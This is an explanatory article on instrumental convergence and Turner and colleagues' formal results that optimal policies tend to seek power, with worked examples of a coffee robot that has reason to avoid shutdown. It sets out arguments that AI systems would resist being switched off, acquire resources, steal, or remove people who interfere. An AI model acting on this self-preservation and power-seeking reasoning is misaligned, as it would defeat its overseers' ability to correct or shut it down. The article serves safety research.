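# Power-seeking and instrumental convergence in optimal agents: why most reward functions are said to favour keeping options open

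## The claim that many goals share the same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. Staying in operation, holding resources and keeping options open, for example, are said to help with so many final goals that one can expect an agent to pursue them almost regardless of its final goal. The argument also applies to people and companies, though most of those who developed it had advanced artificial intelligence in mind. It began informally in 2008, and several groups of researchers later formalized it mathematically, including Turner, Smith and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

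The usual illustration is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used it in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 essay in Scientific American. The robot can't deliver coffee if it is switched off, so disabling its off switch removes one risk of failure. Russell concludes that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable the switch, or even to kill anyone likely to interfere. He adds that this wish for self-preservation is neither innate nor something the designers put in. It follows from having a task, so a robot sent to post a letter would be in the same position.

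### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent values

Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he argues that the harmless goal of playing chess could lead the robot to steal and to resist being shut down.

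The talk starts with a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its goal or software. Such a system can sometimes modify itself. Making its algorithms more efficient would help with everything it does afterwards, so it has a reason to improve itself. A change that accidentally altered its goals would do damage for just as long, so it also has a reason to study its own workings and state its goals explicitly before making any changes.

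The next step, from having a goal to acting like the rational agent of economics textbooks, is the least obvious. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, burning fuel, and never end up better off by its own standard. By the expected utility theorem, an agent free of such exploitable faults must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Competitors and natural selection remove only the faults that someone is currently exploiting. Omohundro argues that a machine that can inspect its own design has reason to remove the others too, as long as the repair doesn't take too many resources.

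Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, took up the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and named five convergent instrumental values. They overlap heavily with Omohundro's drives, which he restated in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

| Means | Reason in Omohundro | Reason in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An unplugged chess robot wins no games, so that future has very low utility | An agent that is still around later can act to make a future goal more likely |
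| Keeping the same final goals | A robot altered to play checkers as well would play less chess | An agent is likelier to achieve its present goals if it still has them later |
| Better reasoning | Irrationalities are openings for improvement | Better decisions make success likelier |
| Efficiency and technology | Finding an improvement costs something once and brings benefits for life | Better methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values |
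| Resources | Most goals need physical and computational resources, and more usually allows a better outcome | With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal |

Omohundro and Bostrom both admit exceptions. Omohundro lists three cases in which a system would change its own utility function: when the function refers to itself in an odd way, when storing it takes a lot of resources, and when adopting a preference for retaliation would deter an enemy. Bostrom gives a similar list and is more cautious about rationality. He grants that a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, but an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by staying incoherent. He adds that an agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence of its own, and that resources may not be worth acquiring if the agent lacks the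 technology to use them or if rivals have already taken what was within reach.

Bostrom is less willing to exempt modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but Bostrom sees no point at which the agent would stop unless it had something better to do.

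He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Nobody feels a drive to file a tax return, but filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it prevents trouble that would interfere with most other plans.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. He first claims that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He then infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Turner and colleagues quote a version that ends with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The inference from what would help agents to what they will do depends on their intelligence, because an agent that is better at reasoning about means is more likely to notice that these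 would help.

A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and does not imply wisdom or good character. A very intelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. For example, a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated motives. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are easy to build.

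The orthogonality thesis implies that we cannot infer that a sufficiently clever machine would come to share human values. According to the convergence thesis, the machine's behaviour would still be partly predictable, because even someone who knows almost nothing about its goal can guess some of its means. Bostrom thinks people could foresee only the broad direction of its behaviour, not its particular actions.

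### The dispute over human instincts

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates the argument with a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine can't play if it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro recalls that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this argument, but some early listeners stood up, red in the face, and screamed. He had expected them to ask how to design safe systems.

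The best-known objection is that the argument projects human nature onto machines. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate history. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but it never acted on AI systems, so they had no need to evolve one. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always go with dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that intelligence provides the means to achieve goals but does not supply the goals.

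That conclusion is very close to the orthogonality thesis, and Bostrom would not dispute it. His paper opens with a warning against reading human motives into machines. He and Russell claim that an agent will seek survival as a means to whatever goal it has, and an argument about which instincts evolution installed does not bear on that claim. Russell made this point in the online exchange that followed, which LessWrong preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He pointed to a simple formal model of a coffee-fetching agent with "no built-in survival instinct", as quoted in a Parlons Futur repost, and called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

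An essay at Human Progress repeats the evolutionary objection that the claim rests on a false analogy with living things. It adds an argument about design, that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control.

The informal version of the thesis could not settle any of this, because "a wide range of final goals" does not specify how many. The coffee robot shows that one goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown, and a defender can add letters and chess, but a list of examples does not show how many goals give no such reason. Finding out requires a definition of a goal, a definition of pursuing it well, and some way to count.

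### A coffee robot in five states

The standard tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP: a model of an agent in a world of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the transition function gives the probability of each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Here is a coffee robot with five states, in which every action has a certain outcome:

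```
Desk ── accept shutdown ──> Off      (stays there)
  │
  └──── keep running ─────> Kitchen ── make coffee ──> Coffee  (stays there)
                               │
                               └────── make tea ─────> Tea     (stays there)
```

Off, Coffee and Tea are terminal states, meaning that the agent stays in them whatever it does. Off is terminal because nobody switches the robot back on, and Coffee is terminal because the model includes nothing after the coffee is served.

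A goal enters as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Following a policy from the Desk produces a sequence of states, and the discount rate γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, says how much rewards count as they recede into the future. A reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. The value of a policy π is the sum

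$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[R(s_t)],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step *t*, the agent starts in state *s*, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance events (there are none in this example). An optimal policy is one whose value is as high as any policy's can be, from every state. At least one always exists. Sometimes there are several: if every state had the same reward, every policy would be optimal.

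This example uses γ = 0.9 and two reward functions. The "coffee" function gives 1 to Coffee and 0 to everything else. The "power-saving" function gives 1 to Off, 0.5 to Coffee and 0 to everything else. It might suit an owner who likes coffee but worries more about the electricity bill.

A robot that accepts shutdown reaches Off after one step and stays, so each unit of reward at Off contributes 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which sums to γ/(1−γ) = 9. Coffee and Tea are two steps away, so each unit of reward at either contributes γ²/(1−γ) = 8.1.

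| What the robot does from the Desk | Value, coffee function | Value, power-saving function |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 0 | **9** |
| Keep running, make coffee | **8.1** | 4.05 |
| Keep running, make tea | 0 | 0 |

Under the coffee function, the optimal policy is to keep running and make coffee. Off has a reward of 0, the same as the Desk, the Kitchen and Tea, so the function neither penalises shutdown nor rewards survival. The robot avoids Off because it cannot get coffee from there, which is Russell's point. Under the power-saving function, with the same diagram and the same definition of optimality, the optimal policy is to accept shutdown at once. Convergence therefore has to be a claim about most goals, or about the ones that designers are likely to choose, rather than about every goal.

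The discount rate can also change which choice is better. If the power-saving function's rewards for Coffee and Off are swapped, so that Coffee gets 1 and Off gets 0.5, shutting down is worth 0.5γ/(1−γ) and getting coffee is worth γ²/(1−γ). Staying on is then better only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, coffee is worth 8.1 and shutdown 4.5. At γ = 0.4, shutdown is worth about 0.33 and coffee about 0.27, because the robot reaches Off one step sooner.

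The result also depends on which states and actions the diagram includes. If a program can only choose among chess moves, the right diagram has either no Off state or no action that affects whether the program reaches it, so the argument about shutdown does not apply.

### Usefulness, pursuit and harm

Participants in the informal debate tended to treat three questions as one: whether keeping options open is useful for most goals, whether agents will try to do so, and whether this harms people.

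How useful a means is depends on the diagram and the range of possible reward functions, whether or not any machine exists. In the coffee world, an agent that keeps running can still reach two terminal states, while one that accepts shutdown can reach only one. The question is how many reward functions favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues approach this with a measure of power, roughly the average value an agent can attain from a state across many reward functions, and with theorems that compare each reward function with rearranged copies of itself.

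Whether agents will try to keep their options open is partly an empirical matter. A real robot may fail to find an optimal policy, or its training may have produced something that does not maximise reward at all. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leave learned policies to future work. When Zador and LeCun say that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world, they are disputing that agents will seek power more than that power is useful.

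Further premises are needed to conclude that such agents would harm people. The coffee diagram has no people in it, so a robot that avoids Off there injures no one. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. He allows that its best plan might sometimes be to serve human welfare, but warns that it would act differently as soon as the situation changed. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into computers and robs banks, which assumes that its utility function gives no weight to the victims and that robbery is a good way to get the money.

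## Measuring power as average attainable value

The dispositional view in philosophy defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which money increases and handcuffs reduce. Turner and colleagues adopt this view, citing Faridun Sattarov's 2019 book on power and technology, and measure this ability with a number for each state of a Markov decision process.

### Options as lists of visits

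An agent's options at a state are the futures it can bring about from there. Turner and colleagues represent each future by a visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of visits the agent will make to every state. For a policy π followed from state *s*, it is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with 1 in the entry for the state the agent occupies at step *t* and 0 everywhere else. A visit at step *t* therefore adds γ to the power *t* to that state's entry. The coffee robot at its Desk has three visit distributions. With γ = 0.9 they are:

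| What the robot does | Desk | Kitchen | Off | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep running, make coffee | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Keep running, make tea | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1−γ), because the robot is in exactly one state at each time step. The only visit distribution from Off has 10 in the Off column.

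The value of a policy is now easy to compute: multiply each entry by that state's reward and add up the results. The visit distributions depend only on the environment and the discount rate, so the same table serves for every reward function. If $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of visit distributions available from *s*, and $f_x(\gamma)$ is the entry for state *x* in the distribution **f**, the optimal value is the best total in the set:

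$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = \max\Big\{ \sum_{x} f_x(\gamma)\,R(x) \;:\; \mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s) \Big\}.$$

We then draw the reward function *R* at random from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and average the optimal value over the draws. The agent chooses its policy after the draw, so it knows which reward function it is optimizing. If it instead had to commit to a policy before the draw, and every state's reward were drawn independently from the same distribution, it would expect the same average reward from every policy, and having more options would not help it.

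### The two corrections

Turner and colleagues don't use the average optimal value itself as their measure of power. They first subtract the reward of the current state and then rescale:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

They write POWER in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word.

The current state's reward is subtracted because the agent cannot control where it already is. For example, two rooms might have the same exits, but the first always gives a reward of 1 and the second always gives 0. Without the subtraction, the first room would count as more powerful by 1, even though the agent can do the same things from both.

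The rescaling corrects for the way average optimal value grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1. A terminal state whose reward averages 1/2 has an average optimal value of 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. The agent cannot leave the state in any of these cases, so the value grows only because the total of the discounted visits grows.

The factor is (1−γ)/γ rather than 1−γ because subtracting the present reward leaves rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by the factor makes the weights sum to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step from the next step onwards. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ and has well-defined limits as γ approaches 0 and 1.

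### Three states compared

The worked example compares three states, called Terminal, Left and Right here. Left and Right each have a neighbour, Far left and Far right respectively, that the agent can step to and return from. The agent can stay at Far right indefinitely, but from Far left it has to go straight back.

```
Terminal (stays there)

Left  (may stay)  <──>  Far left   (must go back)

Right (may stay)  <──>  Far right  (may stay)
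```

Every state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A single draw has an expected value of 1/2. The larger of two draws is below *x* only when both are, which happens with probability *x*². The larger draw therefore has density 2*x*, and its expected value is the integral of 2*x*² from 0 to 1, or 2/3.

At **Terminal** the agent receives the same reward at every future step, whatever it does. The weights sum to 1, so POWER is the expected value of one draw, 1/2.

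At **Right**, the agent can spend every future step in whichever of the two states has the larger reward, so POWER is the expected maximum of two draws, which is 2/3. The agent could also alternate between the two states, but that is never better than staying in the one with the larger reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, and removing it doesn't change POWER.

**Left** takes a little more work. If Left has the larger reward, the agent stays. If Far left does, the agent alternates, and is at Far left on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. Either way it receives the larger of the two rewards on odd steps and Left's own reward on even steps. After rescaling, the odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1+γ) and the even steps γ/(1+γ). The larger reward averages 2/3 and Left's own averages 1/2, which gives

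$$\text{POWER}(\text{Left},\gamma) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.5 this is (0.667 + 0.25)/1.5, or about 0.611.

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.5 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left | 1.11 | 5.79 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Right | 1.17 | 6.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

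Left's POWER falls as the agent becomes more patient. A very impatient agent cares only about the next step, where Left offers a choice of two states, as Right does, so the two have nearly equal POWER. As γ approaches 1, Left's POWER falls towards 7/12, because the agent can spend at most half its time at Far left.

### Seeking more power

Turner and colleagues say that, at a given state and discount rate, one action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. Under this wording, two tied actions each seek more POWER than the other. With uniform rewards, the coffee robot's Kitchen has a POWER of 2/3 and Off has 1/2, so at the Desk, continuing to run seeks more POWER than accepting shutdown. Making coffee then reduces the robot's POWER, since Coffee, like Off, is a terminal state.

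Which of two states has more POWER can depend on the discount rate γ. Suppose one action leads to a room with two doors, each opening on a terminal state. Another leads to a corridor and then to a hall, where the agent can choose among three terminal states. The room has a POWER of 2/3 at any γ. The corridor's is 1/2 + γ/4, because the next step is forced and every later reward is the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. The corridor therefore has more POWER than the room only when γ is above 2/3, so whether an agent that heads for the corridor is seeking more power or less depends on γ.

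For any distribution of bounded rewards, POWER cannot exceed the expected value of the highest reward among all states, because no policy can do better than collect that reward at every step. A state reaches this maximum if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and then stay there. With *n* states and uniform rewards, the maximum is *n*/(*n*+1), which is 5/6 for the five-state coffee world. The Desk's POWER is lower, approaching 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because the robot can stay in only three of the five states.

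The other bound concerns two states that can each reach the other with certainty in one step. If rewards lie between *b* and *c*, the states' POWER differs by at most (*c*−*b*)(1−γ), because an agent in the weaker state can move to the stronger one and lose only one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. The real difference may be much smaller than the bound. Left and Far left differ by about 0.056 at γ = 0.5, where the bound is 0.5. A patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER by taking a step that it can immediately reverse.

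### Empowerment, a measure without rewards

Researchers in information theory and artificial life had already proposed a way to measure open options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe a quantity that captures the options an organism both has and can see. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and hadn't worked out how the corkscrew might affect the rest of their lives.

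Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Channel capacity, a term from communications engineering, is the largest number of bits that the readings could carry about the actions, over all ways of randomising the actions. An action adds little if its effects are unpredictable or the agent cannot sense them. In the *n*-step version, the agent fixes a sequence of *n* actions in advance and takes a reading at the end. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

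Because of that last fact, empowerment and POWER disagree in the example above. From both Left and Right, the agent can end up in either of two states after any number of steps, so each has an empowerment of exactly 1 bit. POWER is higher at Right (0.667 against 0.611 at γ = 0.5) because it also depends on how long the agent can stay at the neighbouring state.

Turner and colleagues object that the horizon *n* is arbitrary and does not depend on the agent's discount rate. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether *n* is even, so it does not converge as *n* grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently. They concede that counting whole trajectories instead of endpoints could repair empowerment. This works for Left and Right, since over three steps there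 are 5 possible trajectories from Left (2.32 bits) and 8 from Right (3 bits).

Counting trajectories does not solve another problem, which is that empowerment includes outcomes that have no bearing on a person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that decides what a person's controls do. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. If the assistant connects the controls to a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 outcomes per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant connects the controls to the goals instead, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or do nothing, which gives 13 trajectories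 and about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switchboard, from which the person cannot achieve any of the goals.

POWER gives the right answer in this case only if the reward distribution reflects which outcomes matter. If each arrangement of the switches is a separate state with its own uniform reward, the person can settle in any of 128 arrangements. As γ approaches 1, POWER then approaches 128/129 with the switchboard and 5/6 with the useful controls, so it ranks the switchboard higher, as empowerment does. If instead only the four goals have uniform rewards and everything else gets 0, POWER is 0 with the switchboard and approaches 4/5 with the useful controls. Empowerment can't take into account which outcomes matter because it doesn't depend on rewards.

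The two kinds of measure are more closely related when every outcome counts as a possible goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) relies on a result by Vivek Myers and colleagues that if rewards are distributed uniformly across states, a form of empowerment gives a lower bound on the average discounted reward. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, similarly prove that for a single choice by a perfectly rational agent, their measure of power is never smaller than a version of empowerment that penalises unpredictable results. They build this measure from the highest probability with which the agent could bring about each outcome. Such a bound still allows the two measures to rank situations differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random one-step choice problems in which every outcome was a goal, and ranked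 them by empowerment and by a measure of Heitzig and Potham's type. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Which goals go into the average

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions as much as on the environment. If the distribution always assigns 1 to Terminal and 0 to every other state, Terminal has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, while Left and Right have 0. In a less extreme case, where Terminal's reward is drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1 and the other states' rewards are still drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Terminal has a POWER of 0.9 and Right still has 2/3. The coffee robot's power-saving function favours Off in the same way.

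Drawing every state's reward independently from the same distribution favours no state in advance, so differences in POWER come only from the layout of the environment. But designers don't assign rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward function. Their main theorems don't depend on the uniform distribution and instead compare rearranged copies of a distribution. For instance, exchanging the rewards of Terminal and Right in the 1-and-0 distribution gives Right a POWER of 1 and Terminal a POWER of 0.

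## Why permuting rewards favours the larger set of options

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting argument behind the main theorems with a moment from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can finish at a cherry or at an apple. Suppose that these are the only three outcomes and that a reward function gives them the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six such functions:

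| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 5 | 0 | Death |
| **10** | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | **10** | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | **10** | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | **10** | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | **10** | Apple |

Four of the six favour survival and two favour death. The particular numbers don't matter as long as they differ.

A second argument gives the same result and carries over to larger environments. In any row where death is best, swapping death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's produces a row where survival is best. The two death rows yield four different survival rows, so survival must be best at least twice as often as death.

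Now suppose there are *N* outcomes, one of them deadly, and each reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability 0, so one outcome is strictly the best. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best because all the rewards are drawn in the same way, so the deadly outcome is best with probability 1/*N*. This is 1/3 with three outcomes, as in the table, and 1/1000 with a thousand. The distribution need not be uniform, but it must be continuous. If a fair coin set each reward to 0 or 1, ties would be common, and death would be best or tied for best with probability 5/8 in the three-outcome case.

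But designers don't choose goals by independent draws from the same distribution, so a more useful result would hold for any reward function, including one someone wrote deliberately.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting its rewards among the states. The table above is one complete orbit. If all *n* states have different rewards, the orbit has *n*! members, which is 120 for the five-state coffee world. Repeated rewards make the orbit smaller. The coffee function, with 1 on Coffee and 0 elsewhere, has an orbit of five, since the 1 can go on any of the five states. The power-saving function has an orbit of 20, and a function that gives every state the same reward has an orbit of one.

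Distributions over reward functions can be permuted in the same way, so they have orbits too. A distribution that draws each state's reward independently from the same source doesn't change under permutation, so its orbit has one member. At the other extreme, a distribution can always return the same reward function. Turner and colleagues allow such distributions, so their results also apply when the agent's reward function is known exactly.

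Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the probabilities that each of two actions is optimal. Then $f_1$ is at least $f_2$ for *most* distributions if every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ under consideration satisfies

$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big| \;\geq\; \big|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|.$$

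The vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Ties count for neither side. Turner and colleagues compare this to an election held separately in each orbit, in which the first option may draw but cannot lose.

A single orbit with the opposite result would refute this claim. However, each rearrangement in an orbit counts once, no matter how likely anyone is to choose it. Turner and colleagues point out that designers may be much more likely to specify some rearrangements than others, but that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

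The power-saving function, which assigns 1 to Off and 0.5 to Coffee, favours shutdown at γ = 0.9, but most functions in its orbit favour running. From the Desk, shutdown is worth 9 times Off's reward, while running is worth 0.9 times the Kitchen's reward plus 8.1 times the larger of Coffee's and Tea's rewards. Of the 20 rearrangements in the orbit, 14 favour running and 6, including the original function, favour shutdown.

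### The swap argument

Counting by hand is impractical in large environments, so the theorems use a symmetry instead. The agent's options at a state are its visit distributions from that state. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if some permutation of the states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The permutation must be an involution, meaning it swaps states in pairs and leaves any others fixed, so applying it twice restores the original arrangement.

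For an example, take the coffee robot and add a state called Dock, which the robot must pass through before it switches off:

```
Desk ──> Dock ─────> Off      (stays there)
  │
  └────> Kitchen ──> Coffee   (stays there)
            │
            └──────> Tea      (stays there)
```

Exchanging Dock with Kitchen and Off with Coffee turns the route Desk, Dock, Off into the route Desk, Kitchen, Coffee and keeps the same number of discounted visits at each stage. The options after going to the Kitchen therefore include a copy of the single option after going to the Dock, plus one more, Tea.

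Write *D*, *O*, *K*, *C* and *T* for the rewards of Dock, Off, Kitchen, Coffee and Tea. The Desk's own reward is the same either way, so it can be ignored. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, shutdown is worth (1−γ)*D* + γ*O*, and running is worth (1−γ)*K* + γ max(*C*, *T*). Suppose that shutdown is strictly better, and then apply the exchange to the rewards. Dock now has *K*, Kitchen has *D*, Off has *C* and Coffee has *O*. The following chain compares the two actions before and after:

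$$\underbrace{(1-\gamma)K + \gamma C}_{\text{shutdown, after}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{(1-\gamma)K + \gamma\max(C,T)}_{\text{running, before}} \;<\; \underbrace{(1-\gamma)D + \gamma O}_{\text{shutdown, before}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{(1-\gamma)D + \gamma\max(O,T)}_{\text{running, after}}.$$

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that shutdown was better. The other two hold because having Tea as an alternative can't lower the value of running. So running is strictly better after the exchange.

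The exchange turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one in the same orbit that favours running. It never turns two different functions into the same one, because repeating the exchange restores the original function. Each orbit therefore has at least as many functions that favour running as functions that favour shutdown.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. A function that gives 1 to Tea and 0 to everything else favours running, and the exchange leaves it unchanged, so it still favours running. In this function's orbit, three functions favour running (with the 1 on Kitchen, Coffee or Tea), two favour shutdown (with the 1 on Dock or Off), and one makes the two actions tie (with the 1 on Desk).

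Turner and colleagues apply the same chain to distributions, replacing the values above with average values or probabilities of being optimal. The permutation embeds the smaller set of options in the larger set, and adding options can't make the best option worse.

### More options from a state, and after an action

Two propositions apply this argument at every discount rate from 0 to 1. By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most bounded distributions. An option is non-dominated if it is strictly the best for some reward function and some discount rate. If *s* also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, it is false that *s′* has at least as much POWER as *s* for most bounded distributions.

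The states Left and Right from the earlier comparison meet both conditions. At Left, the agent can stay put or alternate with Far left. Swapping Left with Right and Far left with Far right turns these into two of its options at Right. From Right, the agent can also settle at Far right, which has no counterpart at Left. Right had more POWER than Left with uniform rewards. By Proposition 6.6, within the orbit of any reward distribution, Right has more POWER than Left at least as often as the reverse.

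Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, *a* and *a′*, available at the same state. It assumes that the options after *a* contain a copy of the options after *a′*, and it has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

| Conclusion, for most distributions | Further condition |
|---|---|
| *a* leads to at least as much expected POWER as *a′* | The agent can't return to the present state after *a′* |
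| *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *a′* | The agent can reach the states that lie beyond *a* and *a′* only by taking one of these actions (or an equivalent one) now |

The condition on returning is there because the comparison counts only policies that choose *a′* at the present state. If the robot could return from the Dock to the Desk, it could then go to the Kitchen, so it would have more options at the Dock than the comparison counts.

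The other condition rules out a third route. Suppose the Desk also had a door straight to Coffee. A function that rewards only Off favours the Dock, and the exchange would turn it into one that rewards only Coffee. The robot's best action would then be to use the new door, so the exchange would not produce a function that favours the Kitchen.

As with Proposition 6.6, the reverse statement fails if *a* offers an extra option that is non-dominated at the present state. The six-state coffee world satisfies every condition, so most reward functions favour going to the Kitchen at any discount rate γ, though the size of the advantage depends on γ. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the Kitchen is the better choice with probability 1/2 when γ is 0, because only the next state's reward matters. That probability approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. Turner and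 colleagues also suggest that Proposition 6.9 explains why optimal policies tend not to immediately break a vase in a room they are crossing, since breaking it would remove options.

The original five-state coffee world, in which the robot goes directly from Desk to Off, does not meet this condition. At γ = 0.9, the visit distribution for shutdown has non-zero entries 1 and 9, while the one for making coffee has 1, 0.9 and 8.1. A permutation only reorders these numbers, so neither set contains a copy of the other.

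In this case, neither the condition nor the conclusion holds. A reward function that assigns 1 to three of the states, 0.95 to a fourth and 0 to the fifth has 20 rearrangements. At γ = 0.9, shutdown is strictly better in 9 of them, running is strictly better in 7, and the other 4 are ties. In seven of the nine, the Kitchen has a reward below 1, and the robot must spend a step there before reaching Coffee or Tea. That extra step overturns the majority, even though running still leads to two terminal states and shutdown to only one. Turner and colleagues concede that these symmetries are hard to satisfy.

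### Average reward over an unlimited future

They get around this problem by considering an agent that cares only about its average reward per step over an unlimited future. For such an agent, one step in the Kitchen makes no difference. The relevant objects are now *recurrent state distributions*, or RSDs, which record the fraction of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. An RSD is the limit of a visit distribution multiplied by 1−γ, as γ approaches 1:

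$$\text{RSD}(s) = \Big\{ \lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) \;:\; \pi \text{ a policy} \Big\}.$$

From the Desk, the robot has three options. It can end up spending all of its time at Off, at Coffee or at Tea, and the number of steps it takes to get there doesn't matter. From Left, it has two options. It can end up spending all of its time at Left, or half at Left and half at Far left.

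A policy is *average-optimal* if it achieves the best available RSD from every state. By Proposition 6.12, the counterpart of Proposition 6.6 for this setting, if the RSDs available from *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated RSDs from *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* at γ = 1 for most distributions.

Theorem 6.13 concerns where the agent ends up. Let *D* and *D′* be sets of RSDs reachable from the agent's present state. Suppose that *D* contains a copy of *D′*, and that no RSD in either set shares a state with any non-dominated RSD outside both. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, *D* is at least as likely as *D′* to contain an average-optimal RSD. If *D* also contains a non-dominated RSD beyond the copy, the same claim with *D* and *D′* swapped is false.

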